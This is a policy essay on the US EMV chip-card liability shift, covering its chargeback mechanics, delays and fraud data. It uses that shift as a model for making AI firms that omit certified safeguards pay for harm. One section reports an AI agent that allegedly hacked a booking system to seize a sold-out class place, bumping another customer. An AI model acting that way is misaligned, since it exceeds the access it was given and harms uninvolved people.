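# The EMV liability shift as a model for AI: making those who omit certified safeguards pay for the harm

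## What is a liability shift, and who pays without one?

A liability shift is a rule that moves a loss to whichever party lacks a specified safeguard, without ordering anyone to install it. The best-known example took effect in the United States on 1 October 2015, when the major card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, made shops without chip-card terminals pay for purchases that thieves made with copies of chip cards. Until then, the customers' banks had paid. The rule is known as the EMV liability shift, after the technical standard for chip cards, which is named for Europay, Mastercard and Visa. A similar rule for artificial intelligence would make a firm that omits a recognised safeguard pay for the harm that the safeguard is meant to prevent.

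### One counterfeit purchase

Suppose a thief copies the data from a customer's card onto a blank one and buys a $600 television with it. The customer notices the charge and disputes it. The October 2015 liability shift did not change how much the customer can lose to an unauthorised purchase. US law caps that loss, typically at $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, and the card networks' "zero liability" rules often remove even that, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. So the bank refunds the $600.

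Before October 2015, the bank bore the cost and the shop kept the payment for the television. After that, the bank could recover the $600 from the shop if the bank had put a chip on the card and the shop had no terminal to read it. If the bank had not issued a chip card, it still paid.

Five parties take part in a purchase like this one. The cardholder is the customer, the issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the merchant is the shop. The acquirer is the merchant's bank or processor, which handles the merchant's card payments and can debit its account. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer and writes the rules that both accept in order to join. The issuer and the merchant usually have no contract with each other, so an issuer that wants its $600 back uses a chargeback, without having to go to court. The issuer reverses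 the payment through the network, and the acquirer gives up the money and then takes it from the merchant.

The data on a magnetic stripe never change, so anyone who reads a stripe once can copy it onto any number of blank cards. A chip produces a new code for each payment (DigiCert 2015), so a thief who records one code can't reuse it. But American chip cards kept their stripes because millions of shops could read nothing else, and copied stripes still worked in those shops. In *The U.S. Migration to EMV*, a brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Alter and Neumann (2015) estimated that the switch would involve roughly 1.2 billion cards and 12 million terminals. A bank's spending on chips therefore did little to prevent fraud until merchants also paid for terminals that could read them.

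The chip also protects against only one kind of card fraud: counterfeit fraud, in which someone uses a copied card in person, as in the case above. In lost-or-stolen fraud, the thief has the real card, so the chip confirms that it is genuine, but a PIN can help. In card-not-present fraud, the thief uses the card details remotely, mostly online, where no terminal reads the chip. The 2015 rule was aimed mainly at counterfeit fraud, though networks differed in how they treated lost and stolen cards. A similar rule for AI would also have to name the kind of harm that each safeguard is meant to prevent.

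### Who pays for AI harm now

In Australia, a user asked an AI agent, a program that can operate websites and accounts on a person's behalf, to get into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer from the class. Nobody was badly hurt, so the case is a simple one for identifying the parties. The developer is the firm that trained or supplied the model, and the deployer is the firm that turned it into a service for customers. The injured person is the customer who lost the place, though the studio might reasonably call itself injured too. The other parties are the user who gave the instruction and perhaps a cloud company that hosted the model.

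The bumped customer has no equivalent of a card issuer. No bank has a legal duty to refund the loss, and no network can reverse it. The customer bears the loss unless someone else is liable, and none of the three main ways to establish liability is easy.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts tend to apply it narrowly, according to an essay from the Institute for Law & AI. In a case against a driver, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether driving a heavy SUV was worth the extra danger to other people. The essay predicts that courts will treat AI companies the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built the system at all. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold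 AI makers liable regardless of care, at least if they see AI as socially useful. An injured person would therefore have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the norms for all four are still forming.

Harm from AI can also be hard to prove. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, observes that people may not recognise that an AI system harmed them, for instance when an employer or lender turns them down. Anat Lior of Drexel University is more hopeful in Axios, arguing that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without having to examine the software. Both seem right about their own cases. Lior's inference works when the event looks wrong from the outside, but a wrongly refused loan looks the same as any other refusal.

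Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In the European Union this liability is strict but depends on a defect, as *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out, so the claimant must show that something was wrong with the product but need not show carelessness. American law has drifted back towards negligence in claims about a product's design. Since 1998 the leading guidance for judges has had them weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on AI policy. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* stresses that product liability in most US states covers only physical harm, which excludes a lost place in a fitness class and most of what goes wrong in an office.

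When parties have agreed terms, their contract decides who pays, and software contracts usually favour the seller. Developers offer software as it is and disclaim liability in long user agreements. Hyperdimensional notes that courts threw out comparable disclaimers for physical goods decades ago. Banks have begun to use similar terms for AI agents. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo updated its terms in November 2026 to tell customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money. A few days earlier, a New York enforcement attorney had argued in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) that the AI provider should instead bear the loss when its software exceeds its instructions.

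Contract cannot help the bumped customer, who never agreed to anything with the developer or the deployer. A reader raised this objection under the Hyperdimensional essay, which leans towards contract as the better way to share risk. Roughly, then, the default between the firms and their own customers is that contract tends to push the loss down the chain, away from the developer, while strangers must prove negligence or a defect or bear the loss themselves. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* goes further, arguing that small businesses and citizens who adopt AI now carry most of the risk that technology companies create. Where several firms are at fault, a court may divide the damages among them, as Colorado's 2026 law provides for some discrimination claims, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

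### A shift, a mandate and strict liability

Some legal terms will recur. Strict liability makes a party liable for harm it causes, even if it took care. A company that blasts rock, for example, pays for a neighbour's cracked wall even if its crew did everything properly. A safe harbour is legal protection for a party that meets stated conditions. According to Lawfare, the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy included one for software companies that take reasonable measures to secure their products. A rebuttable presumption is something a court takes as true until the other side disproves it. The EU's revised product-liability rules, which apply to commercial AI software from December 2026, contain such presumptions about defect and causation, according to Financier Worldwide's *Risks and responsibilities*. Where one applies, the developer has to disprove the point instead of the injured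 person having to prove it.

A liability shift is easy to confuse with a mandate. A mandate orders a firm to do something and fines it for not doing so, whether or not harm follows. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators can fine a company for failing to label AI-generated content. Mastercard told merchants in its *EMV/Chip Frequently Asked Questions for Merchants* that the card liability shift was "not a mandate" and that missing the date carried no penalty, though it added that fraudsters might turn to merchants who had not upgraded. A merchant whose goods didn't attract fraud could keep the old terminal for years and pay nothing.

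If a firm installs the specified safeguard and harm happens anyway, strict liability still makes it pay. A liability shift makes a firm pay only if it omitted the safeguard, which gives firms a reason to install it.

| Rule | Safeguard missing, no harm | Safeguard missing, harm follows | Safeguard in place, harm follows anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Firm pays a fine | Firm pays a fine; ordinary law decides the rest | Ordinary law decides |
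| Strict liability | Firm pays nothing | Firm pays | Firm pays |
| Safe harbour | Firm pays nothing | Ordinary law decides | Firm pays nothing |
| Liability shift | Firm pays nothing | Firm pays, if the harm is of the kind the safeguard addresses | Ordinary law decides |

"Ordinary law" here means negligence, product liability and contract, with all the difficulties above.

Under an AI liability shift, a developer or deployer that omits a certified safeguard pays for harm of the kind the safeguard addresses. A certified safeguard is a protective measure that an accepted outside body has checked against a stated standard. A firm that has the safeguard in place is liable only under ordinary law, and nobody fines a firm for omitting it.

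This is a little narrower than what merchants got in 2015. The card rule made merchants without a chip terminal pay for counterfeit fraud, which was the shift, and protected those with one, which was the safe harbour. The networks could offer both because every cardholder had an issuer that would take whatever loss the merchant escaped. If an AI rule copied the safe harbour, the loss that a well-equipped developer escaped would often fall on the injured person, who has no issuer to take it.

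The AI rule also stays close to negligence law, where courts already consider whether a firm left out a sensible precaution. The shift would let a firm read the list of safeguards before releasing a product, instead of learning from a judge years later what reasonable care had required.

### Who has proposed it

Nobody appears to have proposed this rule for AI harm in general on the model of EMV. Several proposals come near it.

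The closest proposal to the EMV shift, in Hyperdimensional, does not mention payment cards. Companies or a standards body would set best practices, and firms that met them would in effect have a safe harbour. A firm could also decline the practices and keep selling, relying on its own ideas and its liability insurance. That choice makes the scheme resemble a liability shift, although a firm that declined would face ordinary negligence law rather than automatic liability. The 2023 cybersecurity strategy had an earlier, similar plan for software, which combined a safe harbour with a standard of care and a bar on disclaiming liability by contract.

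People in payments do compare AI to EMV, but not to propose a liability shift. At a two-day Consumer Bankers Association symposium on purchases by AI agents, participants suggested certifying agents the way the industry certifies chip-card equipment, and restricting or banning agents without a certificate, according to the association's white paper. That would make certification a condition of entry, which is closer to a mandate. Some participants doubted that regulators could get good behaviour by shifting liability. Forkast's *The Industry Builds Its Own Regulator* compares a new forum on AI payments to the body that guided the American move to chip cards, as examples of cooperation within the industry.

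EMVCo, which maintains the chip standard, published a draft framework in 2026 for card payments by AI agents. It describes a shared record of what the consumer authorised, which could one day help to settle disputes, but it does not cover who should pay. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, states that no liability shift yet exists for such purchases. One reason may be the number of parties. David Tilbury of the law firm Pinsent Masons says that the model developer and the deploying business now join the merchant and the payment provider, and that there is no guidance on how to divide a loss among them.

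### What the card rule had to work with

The networks in 2015 had five things that anyone writing an AI rule would need to find or build. They had a standard detailed enough to settle whether a terminal met it. They had a known set of parties, because every card had an issuer, every merchant had an acquirer, and all of them had accepted the network's rules. They could trace the loss, because a disputed purchase came with an amount, a date and a shop. They could enforce the rules themselves through chargebacks. Finally, they had a party who could be made to pay, because the acquirer could debit the merchant's account.

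None of these is as readily available in the fitness class case. No accepted standard specifies what an agent must be prevented from doing to a booking system. The person who lost the place has no agreement with the agent's developer, deployer or user. A missed class has no obvious price, and someone would have to show that a particular missing safeguard would have stopped the agent. Only a court or regulator could order payment, and the agent's builder might be a large company or one person with very little money who used a freely downloaded model.

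## How did card networks move fraud losses onto merchants without chip terminals?

Under the October 2015 rule, issuers still bore counterfeit losses in three of the four possible combinations of card and terminal. The table below follows the U.S. Payments Forum's *Understanding the U.S. EMV Liability Shifts* (2017), a guide from an industry body whose members include card networks, banks and merchants.

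| Who pays for a counterfeit purchase? | Merchant had a working chip terminal | Merchant had no working chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer had supplied a chip card | Issuer | Merchant |
| Issuer had supplied a stripe-only card | Issuer | Issuer |

### A $400 purchase in each cell

Suppose a thief copies the stripe of a customer's card onto a blank one and buys a $400 phone.

Suppose someone copies the magnetic stripe of a customer's chip card and uses the copy to buy a $400 phone from a shop whose old terminal can't read chips. The copy still works, so the issuer approves the payment. When the customer disputes it, the issuer refunds her and recovers the $400 from the shop, which has already handed over the phone.

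If the original card had a chip and the shop has a chip terminal, the copy is harder to use. The stripe the thief copied includes a service code that identifies the card as a chip card. When the terminal reads that code, it prompts the customer to insert the card. The blank has no working chip, so the sale should stop there. If the shop accepts the swipe anyway and the issuer approves the payment, the issuer loses the $400.

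If the issuer never put a chip on the card, the copied stripe has no such code, and even a new terminal accepts the swipe. The issuer loses the $400 because its card lacked a chip. It also bears the loss if neither the card nor the terminal supported chips.

According to the U.S. Payments Forum's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?*, the side with the more secure technology generally wins the dispute, and the issuer bears the loss in a tie. A shop could therefore keep its old terminal and pay nothing for fraud committed with copies of stripe-only cards, but its exposure grew as banks replaced those cards with chip cards.

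### One dispute, step by step

Visa's version of the rule is dispute condition 10.1, "EMV Liability Shift Counterfeit Fraud". The details here come from Visa's rulebook (2024), and the example is again the phone bought at a shop with an old terminal.

The customer tells her bank that she did not make the purchase. If the bank has already billed her, it must credit her the $400 before it can start a dispute. It must also report the fraud to Visa under type code 4, for counterfeit cards.

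The bank then checks whether the purchase meets the conditions. Someone must have used a counterfeit card in person, the cardholder must deny taking part, and the genuine card must have a chip. The terminal must also have sent a terminal entry capability code other than 5. This code accompanies each approval request and indicates which kinds of card the terminal can read, with 5 meaning that it can read chips. The bank can also win if the terminal did read a chip but the merchant's acquirer failed to pass the full chip data to Visa, so a merchant can lose even with the right equipment.

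Two other useful fields are the entry mode, which records whether the terminal took the card details by chip, by swipe or from a typed number, and the service code, which shows whether the card should have had a chip. U.S. Payments Forum's *EMV Chargeback Best Practices* (2017) lists similar fields that other networks use under slightly different names. It warns merchants that only the data in the original approval request count, and that nobody can correct them later to reverse a chargeback. So a shop whose chip terminal sent the wrong code could lose a dispute that it should have won. But relying on this record means nobody has to visit the shop or argue about what equipment it had that day. An AI rule that worked this way would need a similar record, made before anyone knew that harm had happened.

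An issuer can lose its claim through its own mistakes. The stripe contains a security value that lets the issuer detect altered data. The issuer can't use condition 10.1 if it didn't check that value, or if it approved the payment although the check failed. It also can't use the condition if the service code it received did not indicate a chip, or if it had already reported fraud on the same card number and still approved the purchase. A thief can try to rewrite the service code so that the copy looks like a stripe-only card. The issuer knows which of its cards have chips and can spot the mismatch, so Visa leaves that loss with the issuer.

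The bank has 120 days from the date the payment was processed to start the dispute. It certifies that the customer denies the purchase and, if a cashier typed in the number, that the card has a chip. The chargeback then takes the $400 from the merchant's account. The merchant gets the money back only if it successfully challenges the chargeback (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*).

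A merchant has about 30 days to reply to a dispute, according to ChargebackStop's *10.1 EMV Liability Shift*, a guide from a firm that sells help with disputes. It can show that its terminal read the chip and that the full data went through, that it has already refunded the purchase, or that the cardholder has dropped the complaint. A merchant that agrees it had no chip terminal should "accept the dispute", according to Visa's *EMV Liability Shift Counterfeit Fraud, Condition 10.1*. Since April 2020, US merchants that typed in a card number at a terminal without a chip reader have also been able to offer evidence that the real customer took part, such as an earlier undisputed payment on the same card. Visa's *Dispute Resolution Rules Will Be Expanded for Compelling Evidence for Keyed Transactions* (2019) announced this change.

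None of these replies lets the shop argue that it was careful. The U.S. Payments Forum recommended that shops with old terminals compare the last four digits printed on a card with those on its magnetic stripe, because the two often differ on a counterfeit card. This precaution was cheap and sensible, and it may well have stopped a lot of fraud. But a shop that took it every time still paid for any counterfeit that got through, because the only safeguard the rule recognised was a chip terminal.

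If the two banks can't agree, Visa arbitrates. It can put the whole loss on the issuer or the acquirer, or divide it between them, and the side it holds responsible also pays a review fee. That fee probably discourages most people from taking a $400 dispute to arbitration.

### When the terminal falls back to the stripe

Chip terminals can still read magnetic stripes because chips get damaged and readers fail. A fallback payment is one made by stripe or typed card number even though both the card and the terminal are chip-enabled. Fallback lets honest customers pay when the chip can't be read. It also lets thieves bypass the chip, since a copied stripe on a card with a dead chip can look like a genuine malfunction.

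If the merchant swipes the card and correctly marks the payment as fallback, an issuer that approves the payment bears the loss and cannot bring a dispute under condition 10.1. This seems fair because the issuer sees the fallback marker before it approves the payment and can refuse, while a cashier has little chance of telling a forged card from a worn one. However, the U.S. Payments Forum warned that a merchant that types in the card number is liable for any fraud.

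The fallback rule gave merchants a reason to cheat. A shop with an old terminal could send a code claiming that it had a chip reader, which would make ordinary swipes look like fallback. According to the U.S. Payments Forum, a false code could affect the right to a chargeback on Mastercard's network, while on Visa, American Express and Discover the acquirer could face compliance action. Networks also limited how often fallback could happen, with consequences for merchants and acquirers that exceeded the limits. This policing was necessary because the networks relied on merchants' own terminals to report whether they could read chips. The same problem would arise if AI developers reported on their own safeguards.

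### Lost and stolen cards

Some networks added a second, PIN-based liability shift for lost and stolen cards. American Express, Discover and Mastercard applied it in US shops from October 2015. Visa and several domestic debit networks, including STAR and NYCE, did not.

The second shift covered "PIN-preferring" cards, whose chips list a PIN as the first check for the terminal to try. If a thief stole such a card and used it at a terminal that could not take a PIN, the merchant paid for the fraud, even if the terminal could read the chip.

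| Stolen chip card | Terminal | American Express, Discover, Mastercard | Visa in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers PIN | No chip reader | Merchant | Issuer |
| Prefers PIN | Chip reader, no PIN entry | Merchant | Issuer |
| Prefers PIN | Chip reader and PIN entry | Issuer | Issuer |
| Prefers signature | Any of these | Issuer | Issuer |

A shop with a chip reader but no PIN entry could therefore lose $400 on a stolen Mastercard and nothing on a stolen Visa card. The difference mattered mostly for debit cards, because American chip credit cards usually relied on a signature at the time, and issuers bore the loss on signature-preferring cards on every network.

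Visa's *EMV Liability Shift Non-Counterfeit Fraud, Condition 10.2* describes a rule for lost and stolen cards much like the other networks' rules. The card must prefer a PIN, and either the terminal could not read the chip or take the PIN, or the processor failed to send the full chip data. But the purchase must also qualify for the liability shift in its region, and Visa limits the US shift to counterfeit fraud. In Canada and Europe, the shift also covers lost and stolen cards and cards that thieves intercept before the customer receives them.

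Hayashi and colleagues list these variations among the reasons the American change was harder. Merchants did not get one consistent answer about what they had to install, even though there were only a handful of networks and they shared a technical standard.

### From the announcements to the last fuel pump

Merchants had more than three years' notice of the October 2015 date, because the four big card networks had all published their plans by the end of 2012. Visa also offered merchants an incentive to adopt chip terminals. From October 2012, those that put 75 per cent of their transactions through terminals able to take both inserted and contactless chip cards could skip an annual assessment of their data security, though they still had to meet the security standard itself. Visa's *Tap Into the Power of EMV Chip Technology* (2017) sets out a further requirement for acquirers' processors,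 the firms that connected merchants to the network. Merchants could choose whether to install chip terminals, but from April 2013 these processors had to certify that they could carry chip data. Without this requirement, a merchant could have bought a chip terminal and been unable to use it for chip transactions because its processor could not carry the data.

Debit cards caused a separate delay. Federal rules require every US debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, but the chip standard belonged to a company owned by the big global card brands. Smaller debit networks needed access to the software on the chip that directs a payment to a particular network. Visa and Mastercard did not begin signing agreements to license their software free of charge until February 2014, twenty months before the liability shift.

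The rule took effect in shops on 1 October 2015. It extended to cash machines in October 2016 for Mastercard and October 2017 for Visa and most other networks, and to fuel pumps much later.

The networks had originally given fuel pumps until October 2017. ABA Banking Journal's *Visa, MasterCard Delay Gas Pump EMV Liability Shift to 2020* (2016) reported that Visa and Mastercard moved the date to October 2020 in December 2016. Pumps are much harder to upgrade than countertop terminals. Some older pumps had to be replaced altogether, which meant hiring specialists and breaking concrete, and compliant hardware was still in short supply five years after the first announcement, according to a Visa statement quoted by Krebs on Security. Fuels Market News reported that the National Association of Convenience Stores (NACS) put the cost at roughly $30,000 per store, or about $4 billion in total.

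Fuel retailers still faced some pressure to install chip readers after the liability shift was delayed. Visa's *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed* announced a monitoring programme for pumps, with thresholds for counterfeit fraud and enforcement against locations that exceeded them. Visa also told retailers that they already paid for fraud with lost and stolen cards at the pump, and that upgrading would end this liability for purchases where a chip reader read a chip card.

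In January 2020 the networks were still refusing to extend the deadline for fuel pumps and had just rejected a request from a merchants' group, Fortune (2020) reported. Then the pandemic disrupted supplies and labour. Visa moved its date to 17 April 2021 after letters from NACS, according to NACS's *EMV Deadline Moved to April 2021* (2020), and Mastercard chose 16 April, Convenience Store News (2020) reported. American Express and Discover chose the same date as Mastercard. Small fuel retailers asked for another extension, to October 2021. In Arkansas, equipment was taking six to ten weeks to arrive and another two or three to install, according to FUELIowa's *EMA Requests Card Networks to Extend Upcoming EMV Liability Shift Deadline*. The networks did not move the dates again, and the shift took effect at pumps in mid-April 2021, three and a half years late.

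Other countries started earlier and moved faster than the United States. Britain began its change to chip cards in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006. France announced a national rollout in 2003 and completed it by the end of 2006. Hayashi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to government, since no American authority led the change or required it. The comparison is loose because the American market was larger and its debit networks were more fragmented. The U.S. Payments Forum states that every country that moved to chip cards used a liability shift, but the United States differed in relying on the networks' rules without a government push.

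### Merchants who bought terminals and still paid

To avoid the losses, a merchant needed a chip terminal that had been certified. The U.S. Payments Forum defined a chip-enabled terminal as one with a chip reader and the right software that was also "certified and able to process EMV transactions". Until the certification came through, a shop could have a new terminal but be unable to use its chip slot. Customers kept swiping their cards, and the shop still paid for counterfeit fraud.

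Many merchants were still waiting for certification when the liability shift took effect in October 2015. According to Hayashi and colleagues, the merchants who missed the date because of certification delays were mainly small and mid-sized, and processors may have put their large customers first. Those merchants had done what the rule was meant to encourage and could do little to speed up certification. The delays became one of the grievances behind an antitrust suit that merchants brought against the networks.

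Visa responded in 2016 by temporarily limiting the counterfeit losses that issuers could pass to merchants. From July, issuers could no longer charge back counterfeit purchases of less than $25. From October, they could charge back no more than ten counterfeit purchases on any one card account, and bore the losses on the rest. If a thief then used one copied card for fifteen purchases of $100 each at shops without chip terminals, merchants would have paid for ten, or $1,000, and the issuer for the other five. If the purchases had been for $20 each, the issuer would have paid for all fifteen. CU Times (2018) reported that both limits were due to end in April 2018.

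The relief was poorly targeted. It applied to any merchant without a working chip terminal, including those that had never ordered one, while a shop waiting for certification still lost the full $400 when someone bought a phone with a counterfeit card. A better-targeted rule would have protected merchants from the day they applied for certification, but the data in a payment request showed only what the terminal could do, not how long its owner had been waiting. Any AI rule that depends on certified safeguards could create the same backlog, and would need to settle who pays for harm while a developer waits for certification.

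### The online rule

Merchants were already generally liable for online fraud, and the 2015 shift did not change that. The networks had a separate rule for moving that loss the other way, from the merchant to the issuer.

For online purchases, the safeguard is 3-D Secure, which lets the issuer check who is paying. The merchant's site sends a request to the issuer, which may ask the customer for a one-time password, a PIN or a fingerprint. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) explains that if the issuer confirms the customer's identity and the purchase turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer bears the loss. A merchant that sold a $400 phone online to a thief would normally keep the $400 if the check had succeeded, but would lose it without 3-D Secure.

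Visa's rules protect the merchant by blocking disputes under condition 10.4, which covers online fraud. An indicator of 5 in the payment request means the issuer confirmed the customer's identity. An indicator of 6 means the merchant asked for a check but got back only a record of the attempt, from the issuer or from Visa on its behalf. Both protect the merchant if the request also includes a code from the 3-D Secure exchange, although a 6 gives no protection on prepaid cards that cannot be topped up. As in the four-cell table, the issuer pays if the merchant tried to use the safeguard and the issuer's side didn't complete the check.

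Some merchants cannot get this protection even if they check the customer's identity. In the United States, Visa lets issuers dispute fraudulent online payments for gambling, wire transfers and cryptocurrency, among others, regardless of the indicator's value.

3-D Secure gives merchants much the same incentive as a chip terminal, because if they use it, someone else pays for the fraud it addresses. But Hayashi found that merchants in the United States have adopted it less widely than those in Australia, Britain and the European Union, even though they generally pay for online fraud when they don't use it.

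## Did the shift reduce fraud, or only change who paid?

The shift clearly changed who paid for counterfeit fraud, and American banks and shops quickly moved to chips afterward. Its effect on the amount of fraud is less clear. Counterfeit fraud probably fell in the first few years. But by 2021 it had returned to its 2015 rate on the networks that carry most American debit spending, and the Federal Reserve's figures for in-person credit card fraud stop in 2016.

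### How quickly chips spread

A chip protects a payment only if the card has one and the terminal reads it, so the most useful measure of adoption is the share of in-person payments made that way. In the United States, that share was under 5 per cent in 2015. By 2022, according to a February 2025 study by Fumiko Hayashi for the Kansas City Fed, it was nearly 90 per cent for credit cards and ordinary debit cards and 60 per cent for prepaid cards. It was close to 100 per cent in western Europe, Canada and Latin America by then.

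Few merchants were ready when the liability shift took effect. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 American locations that accepted chips in September 2015 and 3.7 million, or 80 per cent of storefronts, in June 2019. The share was 36 per cent a year after the shift (Visa 2016) and 68 per cent in a later report (Visa 2018). The counts in the 2016 and 2019 reports are generous because they include any location that had taken at least one chip payment in the previous 30 days.

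The pattern of chip adoption suggests that the liability shift contributed to it. Hayashi and colleagues found that in the year after the shift, chip payments made up 46 per cent of in-person card spending at grocery and drug stores and 32 per cent at department and clothing stores, the merchants that were losing the most to fraud on swiped payments. The share was 13 per cent at restaurants, which lost far less, and 1 per cent at fuel stations, whose pumps had a later deadline and cost more to upgrade.

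### Visa's numbers and the Federal Reserve's

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud, in dollars, had fallen by 87 per cent at merchants that had finished the upgrade and by 62 per cent across all American merchants. The overall rate of in-person fraud across all American merchants had fallen by 40 per cent. Visa compared the first quarter of 2019 with the third quarter of 2015, the last before the shift.

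The 62 per cent figure is the better guide to whether the country had less counterfeit fraud. A thief whose copied card fails at one shop can try it next door, and the 87 per cent figure includes the drop in fraud at the first shop but not the increase at the second. The 87 per cent figure also describes a selected group, because a location counted as upgraded only if chip payments made up at least 75 per cent of its in-person volume. A shop that had a new terminal but whose customers mostly kept swiping did not count.

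The Kansas City Fed study found much less improvement. It uses large banks' reports to the Federal Reserve of fraud on ordinary debit cards. Debit payments travel over two kinds of network, which the Federal Reserve used to call signature networks and PIN networks. Signature networks (Visa, Mastercard and Discover) traditionally identified the customer by signature, while PIN networks (such as STAR, NYCE and Pulse) used a PIN. For each kind, the study divides the value of counterfeit fraud by the value of all in-person payments and gives the result in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent. A rate of 9 basis points means 90 cents of counterfeit fraud for every $1,000 spent in person.

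| Counterfeit fraud on debit cards (basis points of in-person spending) | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| PIN networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The 2023 column applies the study's method to newer data in the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025). On PIN networks, the rate rose at first, then fell well below its starting level. On signature networks, it fell by about a quarter, then returned to its starting level. In Australia and France, the rate for credit and debit cards together was around 0.1 basis points in 2021.

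Visa's 62 per cent and the lack of progress on signature networks can both be accurate, because they cover different cards and different years. Visa's figure combines its own credit and debit cards. The Kansas City Fed's excludes credit cards, includes Mastercard and Discover, and relies on banks with at least $10 billion in assets. A steep fall in fraud on credit cards would show up in Visa's figure but not in the Fed's. The debit rate also rose between 2017 and 2021, and some or all of that rise may have come after Visa's comparison ended in March 2019.

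The last official figures to include credit cards support Visa's account, but they end in 2016. In-person fraud on credit and debit cards fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, and the rate fell from 12.17 basis points to 9.34, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018). After 2016, the only evidence that credit cards did better than debit cards is Visa's own totals.

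Visa counted dollars of counterfeit fraud, and the Kansas City Fed counted dollars of fraud per dollar spent in person. This difference can't explain the gap, because in-person card payments were growing, so a 62 per cent fall in dollars would mean an even larger fall in the rate. The choice of denominator matters more within the Federal Reserve's own data. The Federal Reserve's *2015 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2016) put counterfeit fraud in 2015 at 5.4 basis points of all debit spending on signature networks, including online purchases. The Federal Reserve's tables for 2021 put it at 3.6. This rate fell by a third because people did more of their shopping online, where nobody can use a copied card. In-person spending is the right denominator for judging what chip terminals achieved, but it is an estimate. The banks don't report how much of their customers' spending is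 in person, so the Kansas City Fed study assumes that the share is the same as in the industry as a whole.

### Skimming, fallback and the missing PIN

Counterfeit fraud persists on signature networks even though nearly nine in ten debit payments use a chip. The Kansas City Fed study partly attributes this to skimming. Criminals fit a cash machine, shop terminal or fuel pump with a hidden reader that copies the card's stripe and can record the PIN. They then make a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that even a chip terminal may fall back to the stripe.

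Data from FICO, an analytics company, show a large increase in skimmed cards in 2022 and 2023, and the study suggests that the increase may have begun earlier. The 2023 fraud figures don't fit this very well. If skimming was driving counterfeit fraud, the rate on signature networks should have risen again, but it fell from 9.1 basis points to 8.0. Fuel pumps may be the reason. The shift finally reached them in April 2021, which gave stations a reason to replace one of the largest remaining groups of stripe-only readers. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

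The missing PIN is a simpler explanation, since a chip alone does not stop a thief who has the real card. Many countries introduced chips and PINs together. American credit cards, and debit cards on signature networks, relied on signatures instead, until the networks dropped that requirement in 2018. Fraud with lost and stolen debit cards on signature networks almost tripled, from 1.6 basis points of in-person spending in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021. On PIN networks, it rose from 1.1 to 1.6 over the same period. By the same calculation, the 2023 rates were about 4.8 on signature networks and 2.2 on PIN networks.

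An older Federal Reserve survey also supports this. In 2015, the fraud rate was 3.99 basis points on in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN, and 12.78 on in-person payments without one. The difference is large, though the PIN may not account for all of it, because people may use PINs for different kinds of purchases.

Together these trends raised the overall rate of in-person debit fraud on signature networks from 10.1 basis points in 2017 to 14.9 in 2021, while the rate on PIN networks fell from 6.5 to 3.7. Visa's American shift did not penalise merchants for lacking a PIN pad. An AI rule that covered only one safeguard could similarly allow a related kind of harm to grow.

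### Who bore the losses

Hayashi and colleagues measured merchants' fraud losses before and after the shift, using card processors' records of Visa and Mastercard purchases made without a PIN. Between the twelve months to September 2014 and the first twelve months of the shift, merchants' losses on in-person sales rose from 1.02 basis points to 6.88, or from about 10 cents to 69 cents per $1,000. Losses rose twelvefold at department and clothing stores and less than threefold at restaurants. Issuers charged back 8.24 basis points to merchants in the later period, and merchants recovered only about a sixth of that by disputing the chargebacks.

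Nearly all of the merchants' loss came from stripe payments, on which they lost 9.24 basis points, compared with 0.02 on chip payments. The chip figure covers only merchants' losses, and under the rule the issuer generally pays for fraud on a chip payment, so the figure doesn't show that chips almost abolished fraud. The study also cites Federal Reserve figures for 2016 that count everyone's losses. On credit cards, the fraud rate was 12.2 basis points for chip payments and 16.0 for stripe payments. On debit cards, it was 2.71 and 5.86. Fraud was therefore lower on chip payments by about a quarter for credit and a half for debit, while merchants' losses were lower by more than 99 per cent.

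More fraud, rather than the new rule, could explain only a small part of the sixfold increase. Total losses per dollar of debit and prepaid spending rose by 28 per cent between 2013 and 2015, according to the Federal Reserve, and the overall fraud rate on stripe payments did not rise as the shift took effect. The exact multiple is less certain. The processors in the two samples only partly overlapped, and they handled a little over 20 per cent of such payments in the first period and about 30 per cent in the second, so some of the change may come from different merchants in the data.

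The Federal Reserve's surveys of large banks show how the division of counterfeit losses changed over a longer period, on debit and prepaid cards.

| Share of counterfeit losses | 2011 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 84% | 23% | 25% |
| Merchants | 15% | 52% | 44% |
| Cardholders | 1% | 25% | 31% |

The Federal Reserve published the first two columns, and the third follows from the loss rates in its Federal Reserve successor for 2023. (The text of that later report calls the cardholders' share the largest, but its own table gives merchants more.)

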